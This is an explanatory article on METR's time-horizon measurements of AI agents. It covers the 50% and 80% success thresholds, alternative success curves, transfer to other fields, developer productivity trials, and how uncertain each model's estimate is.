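The tasks in METR's suite are long for different reasons. One that Rein described to AXRP requires finding two inputs that produce the same output from an altered version of MD5, an old algorithm for making digital fingerprints of files. Researchers have published attacks on the original, and much of the work is knowing which one to use and how to adapt it. Rein considered the task more about expertise than about a long series of actions. A model that has learned the published attacks might do this task more easily than a debugging job of the same length.

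The most awkward evidence comes from SWE-Lancer, a set of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs that OpenAI researchers took from the website Upwork, with the prices clients paid. OpenAI observed that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, although one would expect price to roughly reflect the hours a job takes. Kwa still could not explain this in the note for METR. Perhaps prices on Upwork follow hours less closely than Kwa assumes, or perhaps hours are a poor guide to difficulty on jobs of that kind. Finding out would require timing people on the SWE-Lancer jobs.

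Sydney Von Arx told Huckins about having doubts about the measure too, until METR plotted the results and the steady doubling appeared. The doubling is a reasonable but incomplete answer to those doubts, because newer models do better on nearly everything, and their time horizons would have risen even if task length were a fairly poor guide to difficulty. That general improvement does not explain the steadiness of the rise as easily.

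The tasks provide more direct evidence. The close fit between human time and the models' average success rate amounts to a correlation of 0.91, whereas Kwa and colleagues found that one model's results correlated with another's at only 0.73 on average. This comparison somewhat overstates how well human time predicts success, because an average over many models is less noisy than any single model's record, and because the tasks range from a second to 30 hours. After the researchers adjusted for task length, the models still tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks (a correlation of 0.40), so something other than length also makes tasks hard for AI.

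Nguyen and Fithian tested the relationship more closely, using 26 models and the 228 tasks of METR's January 2026 version. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The two statisticians replaced that assumption with

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the model's ability and β is a slope that all the models share. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR in effect makes f a straight line, whereas Nguyen and Fithian let the data choose any curve that never falls. Estimates made this way predicted results the statisticians had held back better than METR's method did.

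Human time was a good guide to difficulty overall, and the curve was close to straight over most of the range. But it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was barely harder for AI than a three-minute one. One possible reason is that people spent time reading the instructions, which would lengthen some short tasks without making them harder for a model that reads a page almost instantly.

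Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, was near the bottom of the flat stretch, and o1, at 39 minutes, was just past the top, so the gain in ability between them was probably smaller than the chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. For time horizons of several hours, which lie above the flat stretch, their results support METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, at least on average and for software tasks like METR's.

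## What success half the time does and does not promise

Even readers who know that the chart's hours are the time tasks take humans can misjudge how often the agent succeeds, especially when coverage leaves out the "50%". Newsroom America, for example, wrote about the length of tasks that leading models "could successfully complete", which reads as though they always succeed.

### Why METR chose 50%

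Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that METR focuses on the 50% time horizon because it is easier to estimate reliably. When a model succeeds about half the time, METR has plenty of both successes and failures, so one broken task or lucky run makes little difference, whereas an estimate at 99% success depends on a handful of failures.

METR's formula for the success curve points the same way. One can rearrange it to give the task length t at which a model's predicted chance of success is p:

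log₂ t = log₂ h − ln(p / (1 − p)) / b

As before, h is the 50% time horizon, b is the steepness of the curve, and ln is the natural logarithm. When the success rate p is 0.5, the last term is zero and the steepness doesn't matter. The term is 1.39/b at 80% and 4.60/b at 99%, so an error in b changes the horizon more at higher success rates. For a model with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, raising METR's estimate of b from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise the 80% horizon from 20 minutes to 35, and the 99% horizon from 14 seconds to 87.

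METR picked 50% because it suits measurement, and nobody there proposed it as a standard for useful work. Even the 80% horizon began as "kind of an afterthought", according to Kwa's note for METR.

### The same models at 80%

The 80% horizon is always shorter, often by more than people expect. tdo collected METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, and METR has published the others in this table:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
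|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | about 15 min | 25% |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |

(The figure for o3 is lower than the 110 minutes in METR's conference paper. Opus 4.5 kept nearly the same 50% horizon, about 4.9 hours, on METR's larger 2026 task suite, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.)

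From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. The threshold can also change which model ranks higher. Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had published by December 2025, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had added to the chart a month earlier, had a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes.

As of early September 2026, the newest model on METR's page was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR added it in May, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly three hours if its curve were as steep as GPT-5's, but only an hour and a half if it were as shallow as Opus 4.5's.

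### Working through GPT-5

GPT-5's two horizons are enough to reconstruct its whole success curve. Going from 25 minutes to 137 is 2.45 doublings, over which the predicted odds of success fall from four to one to even. The steepness b is therefore ln 4 divided by 2.45, or about 0.565. That is close to the average of roughly 0.6 that METR reports for its original suite. Putting b back into the formula gives:

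| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| half a minute | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The chance of success falls quite gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5 has about one chance in four of completing a task three and a half times as long as its horizon, and about one chance in 20 of failing a four-minute task.

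A shallow curve also means that a longer horizon improves the odds on a given task only gradually. If GPT-5's horizon doubled and its curve kept the same steepness, its predicted success would rise from 50% to 64% on a task of 2 hours 17 minutes, and from 26% to 39% on an eight-hour task. Those would be large gains, but the model would not succeed twice as often on either task. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), however, attributed to METR the claim that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months.

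### Why METR gives no 99% horizon

The 95% and 99% figures in that table are implied by the formula, and METR has not measured them. Kwa explains in a note for METR that the curve has only two parameters, so METR can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a model improves on tasks so long that it succeeds only 20% of the time, the fitted curve gets flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model does no worse on short tasks. Something like this may have happened with Opus 4.5. METR attributed the model's low 80% horizon to a flatter curve, caused by its comparatively good results on longer tasks.

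The formula also assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. An agent that fails one task in 50 for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading the instructions, would violate that assumption, but the curve would not show those failures.

Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for high success rates, but it would need far more tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. METR's whole January 2026 suite contained 228. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a mistake, so a smaller set could easily miss its failures. The tasks also need to be varied and realistic, or METR might leave out the kind of task that the agent fails in actual use.

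Broken tasks also make a 99% horizon hard to measure. If 2% of the tasks are impossible or have faulty scoring, even a perfect agent will score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon at zero. The same faults would barely affect the 50% horizon.

The tasks would also have to be very short, so the much longer ones in METR's November 2026 suite don't help. METR says very short tasks are harder to design and harder to time people on. It still expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That is a reasonable guess, but METR has no data that could test it at 99%.

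### A horizon is not a coin toss

The 50% is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. Some readers who remember the 50% make the opposite mistake of treating every task at the horizon as a coin toss. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from one attempt to the next only on the remaining third.

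METR now runs each task six times. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, all six would have the same result only about 3% of the time, but they did on roughly two thirds of these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also found more matching results than independence would predict across all 26 models in their data. If attempts were independent, METR's curve would imply that about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be unanimous, because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model, but the actual share was 83%.

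Much of the uncertainty in a 50% horizon is therefore about which task one picks. Someone who gives an agent similar jobs every week can learn which ones it handles, and may get much better than even odds on those. But retrying failed tasks helps less than independent coin tosses would suggest. Six tosses would produce at least one success 98% of the time, while GPT-5 succeeded at least once on only about two thirds of the tasks.

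### Ord's half-life

If METR can't measure high reliability directly, a theory of why agents fail might fill the gap. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord proposed the simplest one: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. The idea is that a long task consists of many steps, any of which can ruin the attempt. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

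P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent's chance of success falls with task length the way radioactive material decays over time, its 50% time horizon is the half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon would be 0.0145 times its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, those would be 44 minutes and two minutes.

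METR's figure for GPT-5 at 80% was 25 minutes, and all four models in the earlier table have ratios below 0.32. This isn't a clean test of Ord's model, because METR reads its 80% horizons off a curve with a different shape. But METR's curves are also less steep, on average, than Ord's model predicts. At the 50% point, a constant failure rate would be as steep as a METR curve with b of about 0.96, while the average b is 0.6.

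In February 2026, Ord concluded that the constant rate was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is less than 1, the failure rate falls as the task continues. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord found it convincing that every AI model deviated in the same direction.

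With GPT-5's 50% horizon held at 137 minutes, the three formulas give quite different answers away from the middle:

| | METR's curve | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| 99% time horizon | 29 s | 2 min | 7 s |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 26% | 9% | 23% |

A falling failure rate makes agents better at long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse at short ones. It does not necessarily mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. METR's data record whether each attempt succeeded, and Hamilton inferred the failure rate by comparing tasks of different lengths. GPT-5's results near its horizon show that some tasks suit an agent much better than others, and a mix of easy and hard tasks at each length could flatten the curve in the same way.

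Hamilton's formula fits the data almost as well as METR's. Ord finds Hamilton's slightly more plausible, but stresses how much the two can differ for very short tasks, where Hamilton's can give a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's. Opus 4.5 also puzzles Ord, because its long 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon seem to result from a lower k, closer to that of humans, but its fitted k is similar to that of other agents. Ord suspects noise in the data and considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

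### Why both lines rise at the same speed

The 50% and 80% trends are similar even though 80% success is much harder to reach. By the rearranged formula, a model's 80% horizon is 1.39/b doublings below its 50% horizon. As long as newer models have about the same steepness, b, as older ones, that distance stays roughly constant and the two trend lines are roughly parallel on a logarithmic axis.

The evidence mostly supports a constant steepness. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's usual method, which gives each model its own value of b, with a version that uses one value for all models. The shared value predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. It also makes every model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the odd ratio for Opus 4.5 could largely be an artifact of fitting one model's curve to limited data. Hamilton's results are consistent with this, since k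 has changed little over the years while failure rates have dropped at every task length.

Even when the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, the 80% horizon lags by many months. With b at 0.6, the gap is 2.3 doublings, so if the horizons double every seven months, agents reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 16 months after they reach 50%. If the horizons double every four months, the lag is about nine months.

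The horizon grows much faster if the success threshold depends on human performance instead of staying at 50%. People also fail at long tasks, and *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks on which an agent succeeds more often than METR's human testers did. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The faster trend suggested that agents would match people on tasks of every length in roughly 2026 or 2027.

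The faster doubling doesn't require faster progress. The measure depends on where the falling human and agent success curves cross, and if the human curve is only a little shallower, a small improvement by the agent moves the crossing a long way. If the human curve were about 72% as steep as the agent's, each doubling of the agent's 50% horizon would move the crossing by 3.6 doublings, enough to account for the whole difference. The human curve is also uncertain, because METR's testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

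### Giving work to an agent that often fails

An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if someone can check the result quickly. Suppose a person would need T hours to do a job, and needs c hours to brief the agent and check what it produces. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person starts from scratch whenever it fails, the job takes c + (1 − p)T hours of the person's time on average. Trying the agent first saves time on average when c is less than pT.

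Giving GPT-5 a job at its time horizon saves time on average if briefing it and checking its work take less than 68 minutes. For an eight-hour job, which it has a 26% chance of completing, the limit is about two hours, so even a job well beyond the horizon may be worth trying if good automatic tests already exist. The limit is lower for someone who knows the project and could finish the job much sooner than METR's contractors.

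This calculation assumes that the person catches every failure and that a failed attempt does no damage. Both assumptions fail if an agent deletes the wrong records from a live database. Kwa writes in a note for METR that tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify may need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. On METR's curve, GPT-5 reaches 98% only on tasks of about a minute, and the curve is least trustworthy in that range.

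Metavert recommends the 80% horizon for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. An 80% success rate seems too low for that, since one task in five would fail and nobody would know which. Errors also accumulate when unchecked tasks build on each other. If a job needs five tasks in a row and the agent has an independent 80% chance on each, it will get the whole job right only about a third of the time. At 50% per task, it would do so about 3% of the time.

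Kwa also warns that doubling the time horizon does not double how much work people can automate. An agent on longer tasks may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take more human effort to fix. The time horizon also leaves out how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves, which someone would need to know to work out how much time agents save. Success rates on real work can be much lower too. By Naam's figures, the 80% horizon for work inside OpenAI was only about 12 minutes in late 2026.

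## Software test tasks compared with other kinds of work

Naam's 12-minute figure for OpenAI and the hours on METR's chart describe different kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score nearly all of them. Applying a five-hour time horizon to any five hours of desk work extends it to fields METR did not test. Even within software, a five-hour horizon does not mean AI can do five hours of an engineer's weekly work, because the job usually involves more than writing code that passes a test.

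Time horizons on other kinds of work could be shorter than on METR's tasks by a constant factor, or they could also grow more slowly. If the horizon on some kind of work is 50 times shorter but both horizons double every four months, that work is always about two years behind. If its horizon doubles more slowly, the lag keeps growing, and METR's chart is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do that work.

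### Mathematics, computer use and driving

For its July 2025 study of other fields, METR used nine existing benchmarks. Each had public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long people take to solve its problems. The benchmarks included competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, competitive programming and two tests of everyday computer use, OSWorld and WebArena.

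Some of these are multiple-choice tests, so METR added the chance of guessing correctly, c, to its usual formula:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

For a question with four options, the chance of guessing correctly, c, is 0.25. When a question takes people exactly as long as the model's time horizon, the predicted score is therefore 62.5% instead of 50%.

Many benchmarks report only one overall score per model, which is not enough to work out both the horizon h and the steepness b. For these, METR assumed b was 0.6, the average on its own suite, and found the h that would produce the reported score. If every problem on a benchmark took people an hour, a model that scored 65% would get a horizon of about two hours, even though it had never attempted a two-hour problem. When METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, the horizons were usually within 25% of the original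 figures.

The human times were less reliable. For one mathematics benchmark, Thomas Kwa wrote a small app and worked through problems to see how long they took. For another, Kwa estimated how a contestant should divide the time in a three-hour exam. METR based the OSWorld times on the lengths of human demonstrations, then increased them because people had completed only about 72% of the tasks.

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
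|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests, science questions and programming | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | METR used a different method | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

Software was not unusual among the intellectual tests, but an agent with a 100-minute horizon in software might have a horizon of only one to two and a half minutes in computer use. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. That may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's structure instead of looking at an image of it. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the intellectual tests.

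The video benchmarks show why time horizons shouldn't be calculated for everything. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But a person can skip through a long video to find the answer, and questions about longer videos don't need many more steps. METR also ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter, and found almost no relationship between the length of those parts and the model's success.

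METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, which gives some support to applying the chart's trend more widely. However, researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect AI to improve soon, and developers can readily train models on problems that are easy to score. METR also pointed out that these benchmarks barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The study is evidence of similar growth across several kinds of test, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of most paid work.

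### What the early critics got right

Marcus and Davis had objected that a model's time horizon depends on an arbitrary choice of tasks. GPT-4's horizon was four minutes. They thought one could probably assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds of human time and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on both. Those horizons would differ by a factor of 40. METR's July study found a gap at least that large between computer use and the intellectual tests, so Marcus and Davis were right that no single horizon describes what a model can do in general.

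They also concluded that nobody could use the graph to meaningfully predict future AI. This conclusion has held up less well, because a different set of tasks can move every point up or down without changing the slope much, and METR found fast growth in several fields with very different horizons. More specifically, they worried that companies were producing a lot of extra training data for software, and that progress might be slower in fields where such data is harder to make and check. Evidence from late 2026 largely supports this concern.

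In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), Epoch AI's Anson Ho argued that most emails take less than an hour to write, so if AI could do most one-hour tasks, people should already have handed over their email. Ho gave three reasons why they hadn't: METR's tasks came from a narrow field, real work often needs success rates far above 50%, and real tasks depend on context that the model doesn't have.

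Ho used an example from Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, to show how much the choice of field matters. If METR had measured chess, computers in the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days. That calculation relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to human time, but it illustrates how little a long horizon in one field may imply about others. By contrast, the best systems in May 2025 completed a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, which take people a median of about 112 seconds.

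Email shows the problem with context. A model can write a plausible reply faster than anyone can type, but it may not have the necessary information, such as what two colleagues agreed over lunch or whether the sender wants the job on offer. Giving an agent access to a calendar would be easy, but recording people's conversations so that it had the same information they have would raise privacy and security problems and require people to change how they work.

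Ho expected scores on OSWorld to pass 85% by the end of 2025. Progress was fast, but slower than he expected. On a revised version of the test, Anthropic reported 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 the following March, slightly above the human score. These results make computer use a weaker example of something AI can't do. The argument about context has held up better, since a model can operate every program on a computer and still lack information about what its user wants.

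In the comments on Ho's essay, one reader expected AI performance to improve more slowly on benchmarks that better reflect economic value. Kwa predicted that these benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but that performance on them would improve at similar rates. METR had already tried to test something similar within its own task suite.

### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 ways in which real work tends to be harder than a benchmark and checked which applied to each of METR's longer tasks. The list included scoring that is not purely automatic, an environment that changes while the agent works, a limited resource that the agent can use up, and mistakes that it cannot undo. A task's messiness score was the number of the 16 features it had.

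Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. In March 2025, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. But success rates had risen at a similar pace on both halves, with no sign of stalling on the messier one. This supported Kwa's view that messiness makes work harder for AI without slowing its improvement.

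The test is weak because even METR's messier tasks were fairly clean. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A trend that holds between scores of 2 and 6 might not hold at 12. All of the tasks also had to be suitable for automatic scoring, so the comparison provides little evidence about work where people have to judge the result.

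METR scored messiness separately from the time a task takes a human, and tested whether messiness made a difference after allowing for length. Marcus and Davis criticized the analysis for treating human time as a measure of messiness, since counting the words in a long passage takes a person a while but isn't messy. Under METR's scoring, that would be a long task with a low messiness score.

### Code that passes its tests

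A program that checks code usually runs it on a set of inputs and compares the results with the right answers. The people who maintain a project also need code that others can read, tests that will catch later mistakes, up-to-date documentation, and a style that matches the rest of the project.

In August 2025, METR compared automated tests with human review on 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects. It gave the jobs to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran the maintainers' tests on the results, and then had a person review the code. The agent passed the tests on 38% of the jobs, but none of its work was good enough to add to the project as it stood. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the remaining problems in the code that passed. The jobs had originally taken people about 1.3 hours on average.

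The sample was small, and the agent used one of the early models on METR's chart. The agent could still have saved time, since 26 minutes of repairs is much less time than the whole job would take. But automatic scoring would have counted those attempts as complete successes, so anyone who took the score as a measure of finished work would have overestimated how much the agent did.

Later models had the same problem on SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to open-source software. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, either for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. If that rate is the same at every task length, maintainers would accept an agent's work only a quarter of the time on tasks where it passes the tests half the time.

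METR's average curve never quite reaches a 100% pass rate, so an agent that must pass the tests on every task to reach 50% acceptance won't reach it at any task length. A modest loss of quality can therefore shorten a time horizon enormously without making the agent much less useful. Someone who can fix the rejected code in a few minutes may still find the agent very helpful.

### Trials with working developers

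In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers to find out whether AI saves working time. They worked on 246 real jobs in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer on jobs where AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

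Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so many readers would have expected it to help with jobs that averaged around two hours, as the developers themselves did. It didn't, probably in part because the developers already knew the code, while METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take newcomers. The developers also had to write prompts, wait for answers and correct code that did not meet their standards. The trial measured how quickly skilled people finished their own work when they could use the tools however they liked, even ineffectively. The result doesn't show that the model was useless, or that the trial was a better measure of its abilities than the chart.

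METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and published the first results on 24 February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the earlier trial took an estimated 18% less time to finish tasks with AI. The confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more, so the data did not rule out a small slowdown. New participants took about 4% less time, and the interval for that estimate also included zero.

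By then, developers' reluctance to work without AI made the experiment difficult. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated the speed-up. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thought the tools were probably more helpful than in early 2025 but considered its data weak evidence of how much more.

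Between the two trials, the best time horizon grew from about one hour to several hours, but developers did not become several times as productive. Even if METR greatly underestimated the later speed-up, working time changed much less than the horizon did.

METR has been looking for methods that do not require anyone to work without AI. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' records. In another pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered one task with an easily measured result, and it compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster either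 one is than working without AI.

### Research that needs judgment

By November 2026, METR was testing models on work that a program could not grade. Newsroom America explained that developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever leads to correct ones. This is much harder for a decision like which research direction to pursue, because people may not know for months whether the choice was good, or may not agree on what counts as success.

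Kinniment and colleagues tested models on work of this kind, in evaluation design and philosophy. METR rated the newest models as borderline above its bar for designing evaluations but found none of their designs useful, possibly because the bar was lower than the standard for something its researchers would use. The models' judgment seems to be improving, but a few ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR researcher Matt Putz expected trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

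OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its own researchers use agents, gives evidence from tasks much closer to ordinary work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

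METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. If each group of tasks is represented by a single length near its middle, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the two success rates determine the whole curve:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
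| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly grew. So Kwa could be right that agents are improving at a similar rate on real work, but people who need reliable agents would still have seen little progress. The 80% figures are much less certain, because they refer to tasks far shorter than the ones the percentages came from. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement may come from choosing better tasks to delegate.

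In October 2026, OpenAI's agents thus did about as well on the company's work as GPT-5 had done on METR's tasks in August 2025, when its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Both are technical work at the same company, and many people would have expected AI to find the coding easier.

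In OpenAI's earlier data, from January to July, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The October percentages exclude successes that needed human intervention.

OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. Running time includes failed attempts and work that nobody uses, so this figure doesn't mean that each researcher gained almost six colleagues. People can also value agents very highly without trusting them to do a whole job. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop", but in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the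 best agents.

### Naam's comparison

Naam's factor of 33 compares estimated horizons at 80% success with the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal work. Similar data from Google gave a factor of 41. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

The estimates start from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Some models have both an ECI score and a time horizon measured by METR, and their scores rise roughly in step with the logarithm of their horizons. Forecasters can therefore fit a line of the form

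log₂ h = a + k·E

where E is the model's ECI score, h is its time horizon at the chosen success rate, and a and k are the values that best fit the models with both measurements. Putting a newer model's score into the equation gives an estimate of its horizon in hours, even if METR has never tested it.

Each increase of 1/k points on the index doubles the estimated horizon, so a steady rise in the score becomes exponential growth in hours. A mistake in the conversion also grows exponentially. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 33 is off by about five doublings, which may be a fairly modest distance on the index.

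In an addendum, Naam discusses the objection that ECI may not be the best measure. The objection is serious because a model can raise its ECI score by answering more science or mathematics questions without getting better at long software projects. The relationship between ECI and the time horizon may also change for models stronger than those used to fit the line. Naam's highest estimate, for the leading models on 1 September, was an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Before its November update, METR had warned that even 50% horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, so there was little good data to test the conversion for horizons that long.

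Another reply is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that has no solution, or to make an idea work when it can't. Like broken tasks in a test suite, these cap an agent's success rate. If 10% of tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would fall by more than half, assuming METR's average steepness for the curve of success rate against task length. If 15% were impossible, it would fall to a fifth.

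Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less than the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks were impossible, the 50% horizon would shrink by only about a third, so a comparison at 50% is fairer to the forecasts. If the factor of 33 refers to OpenAI's 12-minute horizon, the converted 80% estimate was about 6.6 hours. With METR's average steepness, that corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 33 hours, which is still about 15 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's figures. Impossible tasks therefore probably explain only part of the gap.

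Much of the remaining difference could come from whose working time OpenAI and METR count. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the company's code, the same tasks would take several times longer for newcomers like the people METR measures. An adjustment of 5 to 18 times, the range from METR's small test with contractors, could remove most of Naam's factor of 33, but nobody has timed contractors on OpenAI's tasks.

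Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could help explain why the 26.7-hour estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, because that estimate uses the best models from any company. It can't explain the factor of 33, for which Naam matched the estimates to the models behind the companies' own figures.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has been improving faster than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observed that Anthropic's ECI scores began rising roughly twice as fast in late 2025, about a year after a similar change at OpenAI, and that Anthropic was now moving faster. But the connection between ECI and real work is disputed. Anthropic has not published task data as detailed as OpenAI's, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent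 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Without success rates on Anthropic's own work, outsiders can't tell whether its agents have a smaller gap between tests and daily use.

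## How exact each model's number is

Even for METR's own tasks, a model's time horizon is a rough estimate. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom. If the true value were at the bottom, Opus 4.5 would be behind GPT-5, which METR had put at 2 hours 17 minutes four months earlier. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR first published 14 hours 30 minutes, and less than two weeks later it lowered the figure to about 12 hours. Cotra gives the revised interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

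Ranking models by small differences in horizon is a mistake, because those differences can nearly disappear when the models are retested. In TH1, METR's original measurement, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and the March 2023 version 5.4 minutes. When METR tested both again in January 2026 on its larger task suite, TH1.1, it got 3.6 and 3.5 minutes.

### What the interval covers

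METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data behind it. METR draws families of tasks at random from the suite, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within those families, and attempts at those tasks, in the same way. Then it fits a new success curve to the sample and calculates the horizon from that curve. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

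The interval mainly shows how much the horizon might have differed if METR had used other tasks of the same kind. METR calculates it separately for each model, although the models attempt the same tasks. If the suite contains some unusually easy long tasks, the horizons of all the strong models will be too long. Two models can therefore have overlapping intervals and still differ clearly in a task-by-task comparison. Readers can't tell from the horizons alone whether two models differ in this way.

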